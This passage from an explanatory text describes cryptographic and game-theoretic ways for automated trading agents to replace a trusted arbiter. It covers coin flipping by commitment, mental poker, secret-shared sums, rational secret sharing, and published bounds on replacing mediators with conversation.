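But the buyer still has to trust the kernel and the companies that issue the credentials. A seller usually controls its own machine, so it might replace the kernel with one that signs false entries. Attested hardware could make this harder, but it has the weaknesses already described. *InterSAGE* is a position paper that leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work, so its advantages over SAGA are less certain than SAGA's dependence on the Provider.

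### Tossing a coin without a referee

For some tasks, agents can replace the arbiter with cryptography. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple in different cities who have to decide by phone who gets the car. If one tosses a coin and announces the result, the other has no reason to believe it.

The solution is to commit to a choice before revealing it. Suppose the buyer and the seller toss a coin to decide who pays a 20-credit inspection fee:

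1. The buyer secretly chooses 0 or 1, adds a long random number and sends the seller a hash of the two together.
2. The seller announces 0 or 1.
3. The buyer reveals its choice and the random number.
4. The seller recomputes the hash. If it matches, the buyer pays when the two choices are the same, and the seller pays when they differ.

The seller can't work out the buyer's choice from the hash. If the hash didn't include the random number, the seller could compute the hashes of 0 and 1 and see which matches. The buyer can't change its choice in step 3, because finding a different choice and number with the same hash is practically impossible. If either agent chooses at random, the result is fair, whatever the other does.

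Blum's own version relied on the difficulty of factoring a product of two 80-digit primes instead of a hash, but the order of steps was similar.

The buyer can still cheat by refusing to reveal. After step 2 it knows who has to pay, and the seller doesn't. If it has lost, it can claim that its connection failed and ask for another toss. With one extra toss, its chance of paying falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and with unlimited extra tosses it never has to pay.

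Blum recognised this problem and gave a judge the final decision. The judge collects the signed messages and, if one side has stopped because it dislikes the result, enforces completion of the toss. Blum designed the judge's procedure so that a computer could carry it out, so the protocol still has an arbiter, but one with very little discretion.

A smart contract can do the same job. Both agents post deposits and record their messages on the ledger, and the buyer loses its deposit if it doesn't reveal its choice by the deadline. A buyer that has lost the toss would pay 20 credits if it revealed its choice, and 10 on average if it got another toss. Refusing to reveal would therefore save it at most 10 credits on average, so a deposit of more than 10 makes refusal unprofitable. The buyer loses the deposit whatever the reason for its silence, so an honest buyer whose connection fails loses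 it too.

Two agents can reduce the problem by exchanging more messages, but they can't eliminate it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that in any two-party coin-flipping protocol with a fixed number of rounds *r*, one side can bias the result by at least the order of 1/*r* by stopping early. In larger groups with an honest majority, the remaining agents can finish the toss without the one that stopped.

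A fair toss can also help check the accuracy rule. If the seller first commits to its whole rainfall file, the two agents can use tosses to choose which days to compare with an official gauge. The seller doesn't know in advance which days will be chosen, so it can't prepare good figures for just those days.

### Dealing cards without a dealer

Dealing cards fairly takes more than tossing a coin fairly, because the dealer has to hide cards from both players. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) asked in *Mental Poker* whether two people who don't trust each other could play over the telephone, without cards. A fair deal has to make every hand equally likely, never give the same card to both players, and tell each player nothing about the other's hand except that it contains none of their own cards.

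They first proved that this is impossible. In the proof, Alice and Bob each receive one card from a deck of three, X, Y and Z. Alice gets X and Bob gets Y. The proof then lists every card Alice could have received after exactly the same exchange of messages. If X were the only card on the list, Bob could work out her card from the messages. If all three were on it, any card Bob held might also be Alice's. So Alice's list must have exactly two cards and, by the same argument, so must Bob's. Since there are only three cards in the deck, at least one is on both lists, and both players could end up with it.

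They then gave a method that works. It uses locks that the players can add and remove in any order:

1. Bob puts each of the 52 cards in its own box, locks the boxes, shuffles them and sends them all to Alice.
2. Alice picks five boxes and returns them. Bob unlocks them, and these cards are his hand.
3. Alice picks five more boxes, adds her own lock to each and sends them to Bob.
4. Bob removes his locks and returns the boxes, which are still locked with Alice's.
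5. Alice removes her locks and has her hand.

The boxes are numbers, and a player locks a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 23, Bob's secret power is 5, Alice's is 3, and the card is the number 2. Bob's lock turns 2 into 9, because 2⁵ is 32 and 32 − 23 is 9. Alice's lock turns 9 into 16. Bob removes his lock by raising 16 to the power 9, which leaves a remainder of 8. Alice's lock alone would also have turned the card into 8, since 2³ is 8. Alice then removes her lock by raising 8 to the power 15, which leaves 2 again. Real players would use numbers hundreds of digits long.

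The impossibility proof and the method are compatible because the proof assumes players can do unlimited computation. Bob receives enough information to work out Alice's hand, but with large numbers this would take him an impractical amount of time.

At the end of the game, both players reveal their keys, so each can check the whole deal. This also reveals their hands, including any bluffs. Two companies that negotiated this way might not want to disclose so much afterwards.

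The method also had a flaw that could let Alice learn something about the locked cards and choose between them. Some numbers are squares in this arithmetic. For example, 2 is a square because 5² is 25, which leaves 2. Locking a number never changes whether it is a square, and 2, 9, 16 and 8 are all squares. Goldwasser and Micali (1982) proposed encryption designed to hide all such partial information. An agent that relies on cryptography instead of an arbiter still depends on someone finding flaws like this before a cheat does.

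### Computing a result without showing the inputs

Secure computation extends the idea from cards to almost any calculation. Each agent has a private input, and the agents want the result that a trusted mediator would give them if they all sent it their inputs. No agent should learn anything else about the others' inputs.

A sum shows how this can work. Three buyers have lost 20, 35 and 50 credits to the same seller and want to know their total loss without disclosing their individual deals. Each buyer splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring any thousands, then keeps one share and sends the others to the other two buyers:

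| | Share for buyer 1 | Share for buyer 2 | Share for buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 (20) | 610 | 130 | 280 |
| Buyer 2 (35) | 420 | 905 | 710 |
| Buyer 3 (50) | 275 | 340 | 435 |
| Sum announced, without thousands | 305 | 375 | 425 |

The three announced sums add up to 1,105, which gives a total loss of 105 credits. No single share reveals anything about the loss it came from. If buyers 1 and 2 collude, they can subtract their own losses from the total and find that buyer 3 lost 50. A trusted mediator couldn't prevent this either, because the two buyers need only the total and their own losses.

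Refusal is a problem here too, because Buyer 3 can wait for the other two sums, compute the total and never announce its own sum. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) solves this for agents that want to learn the result. The agents go through a series of rounds, each real with probability α and otherwise a dummy. They learn which kind a round was only after combining everyone's shares. If any agent withholds a share, all the others stop for good.

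Suppose an agent gains 10 if everyone learns the result, 15 if it alone does, and nothing if nobody does. If it withholds its share, it gains 15 with probability α and otherwise gets nothing. Withholding therefore doesn't pay if

15α ≤ 10, which means α ≤ 2/3

With α at 1/2, an agent that withholds gains 7.5 on average instead of 10, and the exchange takes two rounds on average. The agents must not know which round is last, because in a known last round an agent would have nothing left to lose by withholding, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The designer also has to know roughly what the agents gain, because an agent that values being the only one to know at 100 would withhold unless α were 1/10 or less.

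### When conversation can replace a mediator

If a group could reach a good outcome with a trusted mediator, its members can sometimes reach the same outcome just by talking to each other. The 2006 paper and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) give thresholds on the number of dishonest agents for when this is possible.

Let *n* be the number of agents. Up to *k* of them may collude to increase their own payoffs, and up to *t* others may do anything, because they are faulty, malicious or have unknown goals. The outcome with the mediator must be one where the colluders cannot gain by deviating, even with help from the *t* unpredictable agents, and where those *t* agents cannot make the others worse off. The table gives the conditions under which conversation can always replace the mediator, and the smallest *n* that meets each one.

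| What the agents have | Condition | *k* = 1, *t* = 0 | *k* = 1, *t* = 1 | *k* = 2, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels between each pair | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Private channels, known payoffs and a way to punish | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| A broadcast channel (approximate) | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cryptography (approximate) | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 2 | 5 | 6 |
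| Cryptography and a trusted system of public keys (approximate) | *n* > *k* + *t* | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A way to punish means that the other agents can make any deviator worse off than if it had cooperated, for example by stopping the exchange of shares. A broadcast channel delivers the same message to everyone, so a seller can't quote 100 credits to one agent and 120 to another. "Approximate" means that an agent may still gain by deviating, but no more than a small amount the designer chooses in advance.

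The 2007 paper also proves that these thresholds are the best possible. A group too small for its row could reach at least one outcome with a mediator that it can't reach by conversation under the same conditions, though conversation may still be enough for other outcomes. With one colluding and one unpredictable agent, for example, four agents that have cryptography but no trusted public keys can't always replace a mediator, while five can.

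Most of the deals considered here have two parties. If either may cheat for gain, then *n* is 2, *k* is 1 and *t* is 0, and only the last two rows apply. In general, then, a buyer and a seller need cryptography to replace a mediator, and they get only the approximate guarantee. If they have no way to punish cheating, the expected number of rounds of conversation must also grow as the permitted gain from cheating shrinks.

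All these results assume that messages arrive on time, so that silence is a sign of misconduct. On a real network, a message may just be late. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to messages with unpredictable delays. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) proves that, with such delays, conversation can't always replace the mediator if *n* is greater than *k* + *t* + 1 but no greater than 4*k* + 4*t*. With one colluding and one unpredictable agent, no general method works for groups of four to eight, although seven agents are enough when messages arrive on time.

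Abraham and colleagues argue that three companies might not be able to just hire an auditing firm, because groups on the internet form and change quickly and may not have time to find an auditor they all trust. They concede that their methods shift trust to the communication channels and, in some cases, to whoever runs the system of public keys. This can still be an improvement, since such a system can serve many deals without access to their contents. But if it accepts a false key, an impostor can take part under another agent's name.

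### True answers need true inputs

If its assumptions hold, secure computation guarantees that nobody learns more about the others' inputs than the result reveals, and that the result is what the agreed formula gives for the inputs the agents supplied. It does not guarantee that those inputs are true. If the third buyer claims a loss of 500 credits instead of 50, the three buyers will correctly compute a false total of 555.

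An agent that lies about its input can be the only one to learn the right answer. Abraham and colleagues cite the example of a group that wants to know whether an odd or even number of its members hold a 1. If a member with a 0 reports a 1, everyone else gets the wrong answer, and the liar can reverse it to get the right one. The same lie would fool a trusted mediator, so replacing the mediator with cryptography makes this problem neither better nor worse.

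As with data feeds, taking a median protects against lies by a minority of the agents, but only if several of them have measured the same thing.

In the dataset sale, suppose the buyer has its own three rain gauges in the valley. The seller commits to its file, and the two agents run a secure computation that reveals only whether the file's figures for those three places are within 5% of the buyer's readings. The buyer doesn't see the data before paying, and the seller doesn't learn where the gauges are, so the seller can't prepare accurate figures for just those places. If the computation also checks the file against the commitment, the seller can't pass the test with one file and deliver another.

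Either agent can still cheat. The buyer can enter false readings so that good data fail the test, then ask for a lower price. The seller can invent figures for remote parts of the valley where it expects nobody to have a gauge. Only independent rain measurements can expose either lie.
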